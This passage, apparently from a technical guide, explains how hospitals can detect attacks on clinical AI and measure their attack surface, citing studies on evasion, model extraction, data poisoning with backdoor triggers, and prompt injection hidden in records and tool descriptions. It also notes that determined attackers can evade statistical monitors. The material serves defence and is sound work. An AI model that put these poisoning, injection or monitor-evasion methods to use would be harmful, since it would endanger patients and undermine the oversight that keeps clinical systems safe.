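$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{share marked} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.135-0.10}{0.80-0.10} = 0.05$$

This estimate is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the hospital assumed a rate of 12% instead of 10%, it would estimate an error rate of about 2%. Clinicians therefore have to measure the checker's accuracy on drafts they have read themselves, and repeat this whenever either model changes.

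Using several checkers reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. When the nine language models read head-CT reports, they often mistook scalp bruising for bleeding inside the skull, which the researchers attributed to the instructions all nine received. If a checker misinterprets an abbreviation the same way as the note-drafting model, it will approve the error. If both models work from the same faulty transcript, neither has access to what the patient really said, so some audits have to check the recording.

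## Recognising an attack

An attacker can choose which cases go wrong, so accuracy measures may barely change. Suppose an attacker altered three head CTs a month so that the model missed the bleeds in them. The monthly number of missed bleeds would rise from about 18 to 21, well within chance variation. Staff therefore need other signals, which differ between the four types of attack.

| Attack | Signals | Where to look |
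|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Score changes sharply under slight random noise; other models disagree; file signature fails | Model server, image archive |
| Extraction | Unusual number or mix of queries from an account | Query log |
| Poisoning | Unexplained label changes from one source; errors that share one pattern | Training data, error reviews |
| Prompt injection | Instruction-like text in a record; unexpected tool calls | Input text, tool log |

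### Laboratory attacks and hospital incidents

Most evidence about these attacks comes from laboratories. Recent confirmed incidents in hospitals have been more ordinary breaches of data security. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) describes an incident that involved no attack on a model, in which a worker put patient data into an AI tool that the institution had not approved. *Data security incident at NHS in Bedfordshire* (Burke, 2026) reports that a hospital trust told patients in June 2026 about a ransomware attack on one of its suppliers two years earlier, in which criminals copied files. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports that radiology departments have become particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks. Someone who can steal images from an archive may also be able to alter them, but a theft alone does not show that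 any were altered.

HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes a demonstration of an attack on an AI assistant in clinical use. In autumn 2025, a researcher at this AI security firm noticed that their own doctor was using the assistant to write notes. Within two hours, the firm's team had found a way to attack it by combining hidden instructions with a flaw in its PDF software. Because the product was already in use, this is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it was not a real attack, and the firm has a commercial interest in the problem.

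Lists of AI incidents can blur the distinction between attacks on deployed models and laboratory demonstrations. OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in a monitor of both incidents and hazards, concerns a laboratory study. No hospital appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker manipulated a clinical model's output. Such attacks may be very rare, or hospitals may seldom be able to detect them.

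### Evasion: a noise test for radiology images

Evasion works because a precise pattern of tiny changes across an image can shift a model's score enough to cross the cut-off. Because the pattern is precise, random noise disrupts it, and the score tends to return to roughly where it was before the attack. The same noise usually moves the score of an untouched image only slightly.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this difference into a detector. Their method, published in October 2026, works as follows:

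1. The model gives the image a score between 0 and 1.
2. Software adds weak random noise, with a standard deviation of about 3% of the brightness range, and the model scores the noisy copy.
3. The software repeats this eight times with fresh noise and takes the median result, so that one unlucky draw does not decide the outcome.
4. If the score with noise differs from the original score by more than a threshold, the software marks the image as suspicious.

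The threshold is twice the standard deviation of the score differences that noise causes in clean images. If that standard deviation is 0.05, the threshold is 0.10, so a head CT whose score jumped from 0.30 to 0.85 would raise an alarm, but one that moved from 0.30 to 0.34 would not. If the differences were normally distributed, about 5% of clean images would exceed the threshold by chance.

The researchers used three public datasets: 5,856 chest X-rays of children, 3,200 photographs of the retina and 7,023 brain MRI scans. They trained three types of neural network on each dataset to separate healthy from diseased cases, then attacked the test images with four standard methods. Averaged over networks and attack methods, the results were:

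| Dataset | Attacked images detected | Clean images wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 95.9% | 3.4% |
| Retinal photographs | 91.9% | 3.7% |
| Brain MRI | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| All three | 94.8% | 3.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate detection because they exclude images that the model had misread before the attack and attacks that failed to change its answer. For one of the chest X-ray models, the researchers also reported results for all 624 test images. Detection was 86.1%, compared with an average of 99.1% for the same model in the main experiment, and false positives were 3.0%. The 86.1% figure probably understates useful detection, since missing a failed attack harms nobody. But a hospital can't know in advance which scans its model will read correctly, so it can't exclude the misread ones as the main experiment did.

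On the 429 images that this model had read correctly and with high confidence, detection rose to 98.0% and false positives fell to 1.8%. The test therefore works best on clear cases. At the head-CT hospital, it would be least reliable for subtle bleeds that score near the operating point, where either a small alteration or harmless noise can change the flag. It is also weaker against large pasted-in changes, although a radiologist should see those. The paper argues that an attacker could hardly adapt to the method, but it reports no experiment testing this.

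The threshold, like the cut-off for the anomaly rate, is valid only for images similar to those used to set it, so the hospital would have to set its own for head CTs instead of using one set on chest X-rays. It can do this without examples of attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold of another detector from clean images alone, for example at the level that 2% of them exceed.

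*VoteAlign* (2026) shows that a detector's threshold can work badly in a new setting. GeoLID, one of the detectors it compared, wrongly flagged 0.08% of ordinary photographs. With the same threshold but a different version of the underlying model, it wrongly flagged 57% of satellite images. Resetting the threshold on satellite images reduced false positives to 0.2%, but detection fell from 84% to 29%. Other detectors did much better, and the best found 99% of attacks on satellite images with 0.05% false positives. A hospital should still recheck its false-positive rate after installing a new scanner, since a sudden rise in alarms may not be due to an attack.

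### Other signs of an altered image

An image altered to fool one model may not fool others. If an attack made the main model miss a bleed, the five small models in the ensemble monitoring model might still find it. However, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska point out that such an image can also fool other models, so agreement between models is only weak evidence that an image is unaltered.

A failed file signature is a much clearer signal. When the scanner saves an image, its software calculates a short code from the contents and signs it with a secret key. The model's server recalculates the code and checks it against the signature. Changing a single pixel breaks the match. The result doesn't depend on how unusual the patient is, so false alarms have a few traceable causes, such as a program that compresses images or corrects a header after signing. The check detects only changes made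 after the scanner signs the file, and it requires equipment that supports signing.

Some attackers have no copy of the model and must find a working alteration by trial and error, which takes many queries. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), two such attacks needed an average of about 23,000 and 41,000 queries when they succeeded against an existing detector. Even the smaller number is more than seven months of normal traffic for the head-CT hospital, at 100 scans a day. A monitor that stores recent images can also detect a long series of near-identical ones. The paper's proposed detector stopped both attacks in every trial. But an attacker who has a copy of the model can test alterations on it without sending the hospital any queries, so model extraction is a risk to patients as well as a commercial problem for the vendor.

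### Extraction: a test for windows of traffic

The simplest sign of extraction is query volume. At the head-CT hospital, every legitimate query comes from the routing program and matches a scan that a doctor ordered. Staff can therefore, without using statistics, compare the query log with the list of orders and ask about any query that has no order or comes from another account.

Recognising an attack is harder for a vendor serving hundreds of hospitals, or for a hospital whose employees can ask a language model anything, because neither has a list of expected queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that compare each user's queries with normal use, and others that compare changes in behaviour over time with normal use. The second kind can detect subtler attacks but needs a longer period to establish what is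 normal. Both must balance detection against false positives, because an oversensitive monitor disrupts service for legitimate users.

Single queries reveal little, since a medical question sent in order to copy a model may look just like a doctor's question. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore test a whole window of traffic at once. Their June 2026 method uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the comparison of average similarities that also serves to detect drift:

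1. The operator collects past queries that it trusts to be legitimate.
2. A language model turns each query into an embedding that reflects its meaning.
3. Software repeatedly draws two random batches of legitimate queries and calculates the MMD between them. The 95th percentile of these values becomes the threshold.
4. For each new window of 1,500 queries, the software calculates the MMD against 20 random batches of legitimate queries and averages the results. An average above the threshold raises an alarm.

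The researchers built 14 test cases by pairing queries from four published extraction methods with normal queries. One method asked medical questions, which they paired with medical questions from real chats. For each case, they tested windows with different shares of attack queries:

| Share of attack queries in the window | Windows that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
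| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The false-positive rate is far below the 5% expected from a threshold set at the 95th percentile, probably because the last step averages over 20 batches, and this average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. An alternative based on the Mahalanobis distance detected more of the windows with 5% attack queries (70.5%) but also raised false alarms in 14.2% of clean windows.

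The method needs a lot of traffic. In a separate experiment on five of the 14 cases, it detected a 5% share of attack queries 74.4% of the time with windows of 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% of the time with windows of 100. In the University of California, Davis, review of note-drafting software, doctors produced about 120 drafts a day, so they would have needed about 12 days to fill a 1,500-query window.

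The baseline also has to be free of attack queries. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of its supposedly legitimate queries with attack queries, the test raised alarms for 62.7% of clean windows and for almost none of the windows in which 5% of queries were attacks. They recommend building the baseline from trusted queries and controlling any updates to it.

Their false-positive rate may be higher in live use. They drew the clean test windows at random from the same collections of queries as the baseline, so the experiment could not measure how much normal traffic changes from week to week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran a version of the test on weekly traffic from a log of about one million real chat messages. A threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 11.6%. The test caught 60% of simulated campaigns that used generated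 mathematics questions.

Khilar's explanation is that ordinary users also act together. Students share a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar requests from several accounts. In another experiment, harmless groups ran a standard mathematics benchmark from 3 or 10 accounts and triggered one of Khilar's own detectors in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as extraction did. The hospital equivalent would be a research team running 5,000 old scans through the model over a weekend. Recording planned tests in advance, with the account and dates, would save staff from investigating many such alarms.

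Large-scale extraction has happened outside medicine. Khilar cites a 2026 report by Anthropic of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and one by Google of a campaign with more than 100,000 prompts. Both reports concerned the companies' general-purpose models, so they do not show how often anyone tries to copy a clinical model.

### Poisoning: label changes and patterns of error

Poisoning can reach a hospital's fixed, purchased model mainly through the vendor's training data. The hospital's own records become a possible route if the vendor or the hospital retrains the model on them.

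*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2026) is the most thorough account of data poisoning in health care. It draws on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and concludes that 100 to 500 corrupted training examples can be enough to make a model give the attacker's chosen output when an input contains a particular trigger, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. The number of corrupted examples appears to matter more than their share of the training set, so a larger training set may offer little protection. For example, 250 corrupted images would make up only 0.025% of a set of a million.

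These results come from controlled experiments, none of which poisoned a model in use at a hospital. Many of the image studies used general photographs, and the language models had at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than many models now in use.

Abtahi then applied the findings to eight hypothetical attacks and estimated how long each would go unnoticed. The times below are expert estimates, not measurements:

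| Hypothetical target | Estimated time to detection | Confidence stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology model | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model for clinical decisions | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduling system | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model trained jointly by several hospitals | Over 1 year | Medium |
| AI note-taker and the records it feeds | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
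| Organ transplant allocation | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive care triage in a crisis | Over 1 year | Low |
| Commercial base model used by many hospitals | Over 1 year | Medium |

The paper gives inconsistent detection times. Its abstract gives a common range of 6 to 12 months, a later passage gives 6 to 24 months, and the conclusion says detection often takes 12 to 24 months or more. These estimates support planning for a long delay but are too uncertain for calculating how many patients an attack would affect. Karolinska Institutet (2026), where Abtahi works, describes the aim as strengthening safeguards before real incidents occur.

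Counting label changes by source may reveal poisoning earlier. Suppose ten people at the head-CT hospital can correct the labels in a training set, and each normally makes about three corrections a month. Someone who changed 250 labels over six months would be making about 42 a month, 14 times the usual number. If every change turned a bleed into a normal scan, the recorded share of bleeds at this hospital would fall from 6% to 4.6%. In the vendor's pooled set of a million scans, the share would fall only from 6% to 5.975%. Changes must therefore be counted before the data are pooled, and the records must show who changed each label, when and why. Counting helps only against attacks that change labels. A new reporting rule can also cause a burst of corrections, but staff should be able to name the rule.

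Errors caused by poisoning may be confined to inputs that contain one pattern, called a trigger. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* found that poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general tests. Overall sensitivity at the head-CT hospital would also change little. If a trigger appeared in 1% of scans with a bleed and the model missed every bleed in those scans, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 89.1%, or fewer than two extra missed bleeds a month. Sentinel cases would reveal the problem only if at least one contained the trigger.

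Staff therefore have to look for features that the missed bleeds share. In a normal month with 18 missed bleeds, a feature present in 5% of scans should appear in about one of them. It would appear in five or more by chance less than once in 500 months. But if staff checked 50 such features every month, at least one would reach that level by chance about once a year. A pattern is more convincing if it recurs the following month, or if an older version of the model finds the bleeds that the current one missed.

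Abtahi proposes a more elaborate version of that comparison, in which several models from different vendors and earlier versions of the current model would read the same cases. Staff would look for disagreement that rises in one group of patients, begins abruptly or is concentrated in one kind of decision. Abtahi states that nobody has validated this scheme, which builds on his earlier work, and that its cost and number of false alarms are unknown. Keeping the previous version of a model and running it on the cases the current one got wrong would be a cheaper start.

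A shared pattern among errors does not prove an attack. Abtahi notes that errors caused by poisoning in one demographic group could look like familiar health disparities, so they might not be investigated. They can also look like bias in the original training data or the effect of a new scanner. Privacy rules in the United States and the European Union make it harder to search for patterns across patients and hospitals, although Abtahi regards this as a practical obstacle rather than a complete legal barrier.

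### Prompt injection: suspicious text and unexpected actions

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it has no reliable way to tell them apart. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, in which a user types the hostile instruction, from indirect injection, in which the instruction is contained in something the model reads. Indirect injection is the greater worry for note-drafting software because it can happen even when the doctor using the software is honest.

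*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* tested three commercial models in 216 simulated patient conversations, half of which contained a prompt injection. The attack succeeded in 102 of those 108 conversations, leading the models to recommend unsafe treatments, including drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy. Two models failed in all 36 of their attacked conversations, and the third failed in 30 of 36. This is strong evidence that those models were vulnerable, but no real patients took part, and the success rate may not apply to newer models or to software with additional safeguards.

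An obvious defence is to scan incoming text for sentences that look like commands to software. *Research on Security Enhancement Methods* (2026) calculates a risk score for this purpose:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}f + \tfrac{1}{3}D + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-C)$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of abnormal commands, $D$ is the strength of any attempt in the text to change the model's role, and $C$ is how reasonable the text's control statements are. If a referral letter scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 respectively, its risk is (0.6 + 0.9 + (1 − 0.3)) / 3 ≈ 0.73. The system raises an alarm if the risk reaches a set limit. The equal weights are a choice that a hospital would need to check on its own records.

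Malicious commands are hard to spot in medical text because clinical notes are full of legitimate ones, such as "Stop warfarin" and "disregard the previous potassium result". Software has to distinguish instructions meant for a clinician from those meant for a machine, and a filter tuned on ordinary web text could raise many false alarms. Text that people cannot see is more suspicious, because a doctor rarely has a reason to write it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* notes that instructions can be hidden in invisible characters, metadata and images. Comparing what the model receives with what appears on the screen is therefore a simple and worthwhile check.

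According to *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), input filters detect 60% to 80% of injection attempts. More advanced protections reach up to 95% against known types of attack but have substantial gaps against new ones. The paper also cites evidence that models elaborate on invented clinical details in 50% to 82% of cases. A false allergy or laboratory result contains no command, so a filter for instructions would miss it, and only a check against the source record could catch it.

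A successful injection can also be medically harmless, as when a model adds an innocuous phrase, or it can endanger a patient, as when the model leaves out a penicillin allergy. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of 9,697 medical cases, therefore measures clinical harm as well as whether the model follows the injected instruction. It covers direct instructions and those that arrive in retrieved documents. A hospital testing its own software should likewise record the harm that each successful injection could cause.

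Unexpected tool calls are a better signal of an attack than suspicious wording. Some language models can use tools, which are other software for tasks such as searching records, sending messages or placing orders. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* explains that a successful injection can then trigger real actions with the system's privileges. A note-drafting model may need to read one patient's record and save one draft. If it tries to open another patient's record or send an email, the software should block the request and log it. The expected number of such calls is close to zero, so each one is worth checking, though a software update that adds a feature can also cause them.

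Hostile text can also come from the tools. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) examines instructions hidden in a tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. Language models asked to spot these instructions often miss them when they resemble routine requirements. The paper proposes comparing the description with a summary of the tool's code, which would reveal a mismatch if a tool described as a drug lookup also sent data elsewhere. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) checks the text that a tool returns before the model reads it, but warns that checking content cannot replace limits on what the tools may do.

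An injection may start as ordinary data tampering. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that an attacker who can alter a database can plant text that later becomes part of a prompt. Access logs for the guidelines and records that a model retrieves are therefore useful evidence. They also help separate injection from poisoning, which staff may confuse because both cause strange answers. If a strange answer disappears when staff remove one document from the prompt, that document is the likely cause. If it persists with clean inputs, staff need to examine the model itself.

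### Why most alarms will be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one scan in 100,000 is manipulated, and a detector catches 95% of manipulated scans and wrongly marks 1% of the others. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.00001\times0.95}{0.00001\times0.95+0.99999\times0.01}\approx0.00095$$

or a little less than one in 1,000. The head-CT hospital would take nearly three years to scan 100,000 heads. During that time it would investigate about 1,000 false alarms, roughly one a day, for a single manipulated scan. By then, staff might well dismiss the real alarm as quickly as all the others.

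| Detector | False alarms per 100,000 scans | False alarms for each manipulated scan caught |
|---|---|---|
| Noise test as measured (94.8% detection, 3.0% false positives) | 3,000 | About 3,200 |
| 95% detection, 1% false positives | 1,000 | About 1,050 |
| 95% detection, 0.05% false positives | 50 | About 53 |

Reducing false positives matters far more than improving detection, since raising detection from 95% to 100% would hardly change the middle row. The rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often attackers manipulate scans. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the same detector would raise about 11 false alarms for each real one.

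Combining unrelated signals can reduce false alarms to a manageable number. Suppose one untouched scan in 1,000 fails its signature check, for reasons unrelated to the noise test. Of the 1,000 false alarms from the noise test, only about one would also have a failed signature. Software can compare the two results, so a radiologist doesn't have to look at the other 999. This calculation doesn't hold if the same thing can trigger both signals, such as a compression program that changes the pixels after signing.

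Detectors are also better at revealing an attack on many scans than on a single scan. The head-CT hospital processes 100 scans a day, so with a 1% false-positive rate it expects about one false alarm a day and would rarely see five. If an attacker altered ten of the day's scans, the detector would raise about ten alarms. The daily count would make the problem obvious even if no single alarm was convincing.

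The same arithmetic applies to traffic windows. An operator that tested its traffic once a week would have a false alarm about every six years at the 0.3% rate Liu and colleagues measured, but about six a year at Khilar's 11.6%. Six investigations a year may be acceptable for a large vendor, but much less so for a hospital with one part-time security analyst.

### What a quiet monitor shows

If the 95% detector raises no alarm for a scan, the chance that somebody manipulated the scan falls from one in 100,000 to about one in two million. That chance is so low mostly because of the assumption that attacks are rare. The absence of an alarm makes manipulation only about 20 times less likely, and only for the kinds of attack on which the researchers measured the 95%.

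A longer period without alerts can be stronger evidence that no persistent attack is under way. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the traffic monitor missed 41% of windows in which 5% of queries came from an attack. If the windows were independent, a similar campaign would go undetected for three in a row only about 7% of the time. A smaller campaign, or one with queries closer to normal use, could go undetected for much longer.

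Determined attackers can evade statistical monitors. A monitor that raises no alarms is therefore evidence against crude or large attacks of the types it can detect, but not evidence that nobody has tampered with the system. Requiring valid signatures, matching every query to an order and blocking tool permissions offer firmer protection because they restrict what an attacker can do, even when the attack does not look unusual.

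An absence of alarms can also mean that the monitor has stopped working. To check, the hospital can use a separate test account each month to send a harmless altered scan and a dummy record containing an obvious instruction to the note-drafting model. If neither raises an alarm, the lack of alarms in the preceding weeks is very little evidence that no attack occurred.

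## Measuring the attack surface

Detectors miss some attacks, so a hospital also needs to know how many ways there are into the system and how easily an attacker could use each one. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker could put data in, take data out or change the system. Staff can measure it before any attack happens, which helps because confirmed attacks on clinical models are rare.

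### Listing the entry points

A practical way to start is to follow one scan from the scanner to the reading list and write down every program that handles it. Staff then do the same for the software, noting who can log in, who can install a new version and who supplied each part. For the head-CT model, and for any language model the hospital adds, the list might look like this:

| Entry point | What an attacker could do there | Where staff can find it |
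|---|---|---|
| Scanner and image archive | Alter an image or its header | Routing program's settings |
| Patient-record feed | Insert a false result or a hidden instruction | Record system's list of connections |
| Programming interface, through which other software queries the model | Copy the model by sending many queries | Vendor's manual, scan of open network ports |
| Vendor's remote access | Change settings or copy data | Firewall rules, service contract |
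| Update channel | Install altered software | Vendor's update procedure |
| Retraining data | Corrupt cases or labels | Data-sharing agreements, label history |
| Third-party components | Exploit a flaw in another company's code | Software bill of materials (a list of components) |
| Tools that a language model may call | Read or change records, send messages | Tool permissions |

The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that manufacturers give users a list of network ports and other interfaces, with the purpose of each, the direction of data flow and the approved destinations. Staff can check this list against a network scan. If the vendor lists three open ports on the head-CT server and the scan finds five, someone has to explain the other two. A single scan can miss a connection that the vendor opens only for maintenance, so staff should also check several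 months of firewall logs. The list should include physical sockets too, because the FDA treats a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if an engineer uses the port only briefly for servicing.

Some attack routes involve no break-in. Abtahi describes a hypothetical attack in which a group of people attend appointments as fake patients and recite scripted histories. An AI note-taker records what they say, and the records later become training data for other models. Abtahi estimates, with low confidence, that such a campaign would cost $50,000 to $200,000, and it has no known precedent. A network scan would not reveal this route. To find it, staff would have to ask where the retraining data come from and who can add to them. The people who can add data include radiology technicians and research coordinators with ordinary permissions.

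### The Manadhata–Wing metric

A list of entry points gives a USB socket in a locked room the same weight as an open connection to the internet. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later developed the idea into a metric that weights each opportunity. It covers three kinds of resource:

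- Methods are operations that take data in or send data out, such as receiving a scan.
- Channels are the connections that carry the data, such as a network link.
- Data items are stored things that both the attacker and the system can reach, such as a settings file.

Each resource contributes its damage potential $d$ divided by the effort $e$ that an attacker needs to reach it. The attack surface is a set of three sums:

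$$\left(\sum_{\text{methods}} \frac{d}{e},\quad \sum_{\text{channels}} \frac{d}{e},\quad \sum_{\text{data}} \frac{d}{e}\right)$$

An analyst estimates damage potential from technical properties, such as the privileges a method runs with, and estimates effort from the access rights an attacker would first need to obtain. A method therefore counts for more if it runs with administrator privileges or if anybody can use it without logging in. Keeping the sums separate avoids having to decide how many open connections are as bad as one unprotected file.

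The metric measures how much of a system an attacker could try to use, including through undiscovered flaws. By design, it doesn't count known bugs.

### Adding a model that drafts reports

Suppose the head-CT hospital adds a language model that reads a patient's letters and notes, drafts the radiology report and saves it in the record. At first the software can open and change any patient's record. All the scores below are illustrative, on this invented scale:

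| Score | Damage potential | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes one patient's flag | Send the hospital a letter |
| 2 | Changes many patients' flags | Use an ordinary staff account |
| 3 | Exposes or changes one patient's record | Get onto the internal network |
| 4 | Exposes or changes many patients' records | Use an administrator's account |
| 5 | Takes control of the server | Break into a vendor's own systems |

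The first eight rows of the next table describe the head-CT model alone, and the last six describe what the language model adds.

| Resource | Type | Damage ÷ effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a scan | Method | 1 ÷ 3 | 0.33 |
| Send a flag to the reading list | Method | 1 ÷ 3 | 0.33 |
| Let a vendor's engineer log in | Method | 5 ÷ 4 | 1.25 |
| Install an update | Method | 5 ÷ 5 | 1.00 |
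| Imaging network | Channel | 2 ÷ 3 | 0.67 |
| Vendor's remote connection | Channel | 5 ÷ 4 | 1.25 |
| Stored scans and headers | Data | 1 ÷ 3 | 0.33 |
| Settings file with the operating point | Data | 2 ÷ 4 | 0.50 |
| Read from the record | Method | 4 ÷ 2 | 2.00 |
| Write to the record | Method | 4 ÷ 2 | 2.00 |
| Connection to the record system | Channel | 4 ÷ 3 | 1.33 |
| Connection to the language model's provider | Channel | 4 ÷ 5 | 0.80 |
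| Letters and notes that the language model reads | Data | 4 ÷ 1 | 4.00 |
| Standing instructions to the language model | Data | 4 ÷ 4 | 1.00 |

Adding up each type gives the attack surface before and after the change, and after two possible restrictions:

| Configuration | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-CT model alone | 2.92 | 1.92 | 0.83 |
| With the language model | 6.92 | 4.05 | 5.83 |
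| Language model limited to the current patient's record | 5.92 | 4.05 | 4.83 |
| Same limit, and no letters from outside the hospital | 5.92 | 4.05 | 3.33 |

Adding the language model roughly doubles the first two sums and multiplies the third, the data sum, by seven. Most of that sum's increase comes from one row, because anyone who can send the hospital a letter can put text in front of the model. Limiting the software to the current patient reduces the damage such a letter could do from 4 to 3. Excluding outside letters raises the effort from 1 to 2, since an attacker would then need a staff account to plant an instruction in a note. Neither restriction brings the data sum close to its original value. Requiring a radiologist to sign each draft before it enters the record would help further, provided the radiologist reads the draft.

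The size of these increases depends heavily on the scoring scale. Taking control of the server scores only five times as much as changing one flag, which is hard to defend when the server handles every patient. If taking control scored 50 instead of 5, adding the language model would raise the methods sum from 23.2 to 27.2, an increase of 17% instead of 137%. Reporting that the system had become "137% more exposed" would therefore be a mistake. The direction of the change is more reliable, since an extra entry point can only add to a sum. The largest new contribution is also more reliable, and staff can use it to decide where to look first. A hospital should settle on one scale before comparing versions, and should not compare its scores with another hospital's.

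### Six practical measures

The weighted scores require new judgements after every change to the system. For routine monitoring, plain counts and percentages are easier to produce and check.

| Measure | Definition | Unit | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed interfaces | Ports and other interfaces that accept connections from outside the model's server | Count | Hospital, except in the vendor's cloud |
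| Privileged accounts | Accounts that can change the model, its settings or its logs | Count | Hospital for its own accounts, vendor for its engineers |
| Components with known exploited vulnerabilities | Components with a flaw that attackers have already used | Count | Hospital, if the vendor supplies a component list |
| Time to patch | Time from finding a flaw to releasing a patch, and from release to installation | Days | Vendor for the release, hospital for the installation |
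| Verified signatures | Models whose signature the server checks before loading them | % of models in use | Hospital, if the software reports the check |
| Traffic logged | Connections that appear in a log stored away from the server | % of connections | Hospital on its own network, vendor in its cloud |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, so software can check a component list against it every day. An attacker may not be able to use a matching flaw in this product, because the vulnerable function may be switched off or unreachable. Usually only the vendor can tell, so staff should count the component as vulnerable until the vendor answers.

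Time to patch should be measured separately for the vendor and the hospital because each is responsible for part of it. Suppose the vendor learns of a flaw on 1 March and releases a patch on 30 April, and the hospital installs it on 29 July. The vendor took 60 days and the hospital took 90. If only the 150-day total were reported, each could blame the other. Delays can be far longer. *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026) gives an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment. The figure comes from an announcement about a company's research into faster patching, so it is better as a warning than as a benchmark. The announcement plausibly attributes the delays to security teams lacking the staff to install every update and clinicians putting updates off because they fear disruption.

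A vendor can sign a model file, much as a scanner signs an image. A hospital can then measure the share of its models whose signatures are checked before loading. If it runs 12 models and checks nine, the share is 75%. The check would stop a server from loading a file that an attacker had swapped in, but it would not reveal poisoned training data, because the vendor would unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

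Calculating the share of traffic logged requires an independent count of connections, because unlogged connections can't be counted from the log itself. If the firewall counts 400 connections to the head-CT server in a day and the log contains 380, the share is 95%. But if the 20 missing connections were all of the vendor's remote-access traffic, the hospital has no record of activity on the channel that gives an attacker the most control. The share is therefore worth calculating separately for each channel.

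Hospitals cannot see how many of the vendor's engineers share one remote login, who can edit the training data or how long the vendor has known about an unpatched flaw. They can ask for the contract to require this information, ideally in a quarterly report, and it is much easier to get before signing than afterwards.

### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

US law already requires some of this information. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers any "cyber device", which is a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. A networked image reader would normally qualify. For applications submitted since 29 March 2023, the manufacturer must give the FDA a software bill of materials and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release. It must also release patches on a regular, justified cycle,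 and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. An older product may have none of this documentation unless a later change to the product required a new application.

The FDA guidance of 3 February 2026 explains how to meet these duties and adds recommendations that are not binding. Several of them are relevant to the inventory and the six measures:

- The manufacturer should assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay messages.
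- It should analyse how an attack could harm many patients at once.
- Accounts should have only the privileges they need, and engineers with privileged access should use more than a password where needed.
- Devices should reject connections and updates that they cannot authenticate, and should store security logs elsewhere.
- The manufacturer should have testers try to break in, and should repeat security testing after release, for example every year.
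- It should track the percentage of identified vulnerabilities it has patched, the time from identification to patch, and the time from patch to full installation in the field, as far as it knows.

The FDA guidance lists changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connections as they were. This part of the guidance fits AI poorly because a retrained model could meet that description, even though retraining is how poisoned data get in. A hospital should ask about the training data behind each new version, even if the vendor describes the update as having no security impact.

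A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of everything in a program, including the components on which other components depend. If researchers find a serious flaw in a library that many products use to open images, the hospital can use the SBOMs for its 12 models to find out within minutes which ones contain the library, instead of writing to every vendor and waiting for replies. The FDA also recommends stating whether each component's supplier still maintains it and when support will end, so that a hospital knows in advance which components will lose support.

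CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published with partner agencies in July 2026, adds a hash, a short code calculated from a file, for each component. If an installed file's hash differs from the one on the list, the file is not the one the vendor described. The FDA's guidance, written before this update, still refers manufacturers to a 2021 document, so hospitals may have to request the new fields themselves.

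An ordinary SBOM might list a model as a single file and omit how the vendor made it. In May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies released a version for AI. According to CyberScoop, it also covers the models, the datasets used over a model's life, the infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. It is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that it could help organisations meet some duties under the EU AI Act. Even a complete list would only name the datasets, so it would not reveal 250 corrupted images in one of them.

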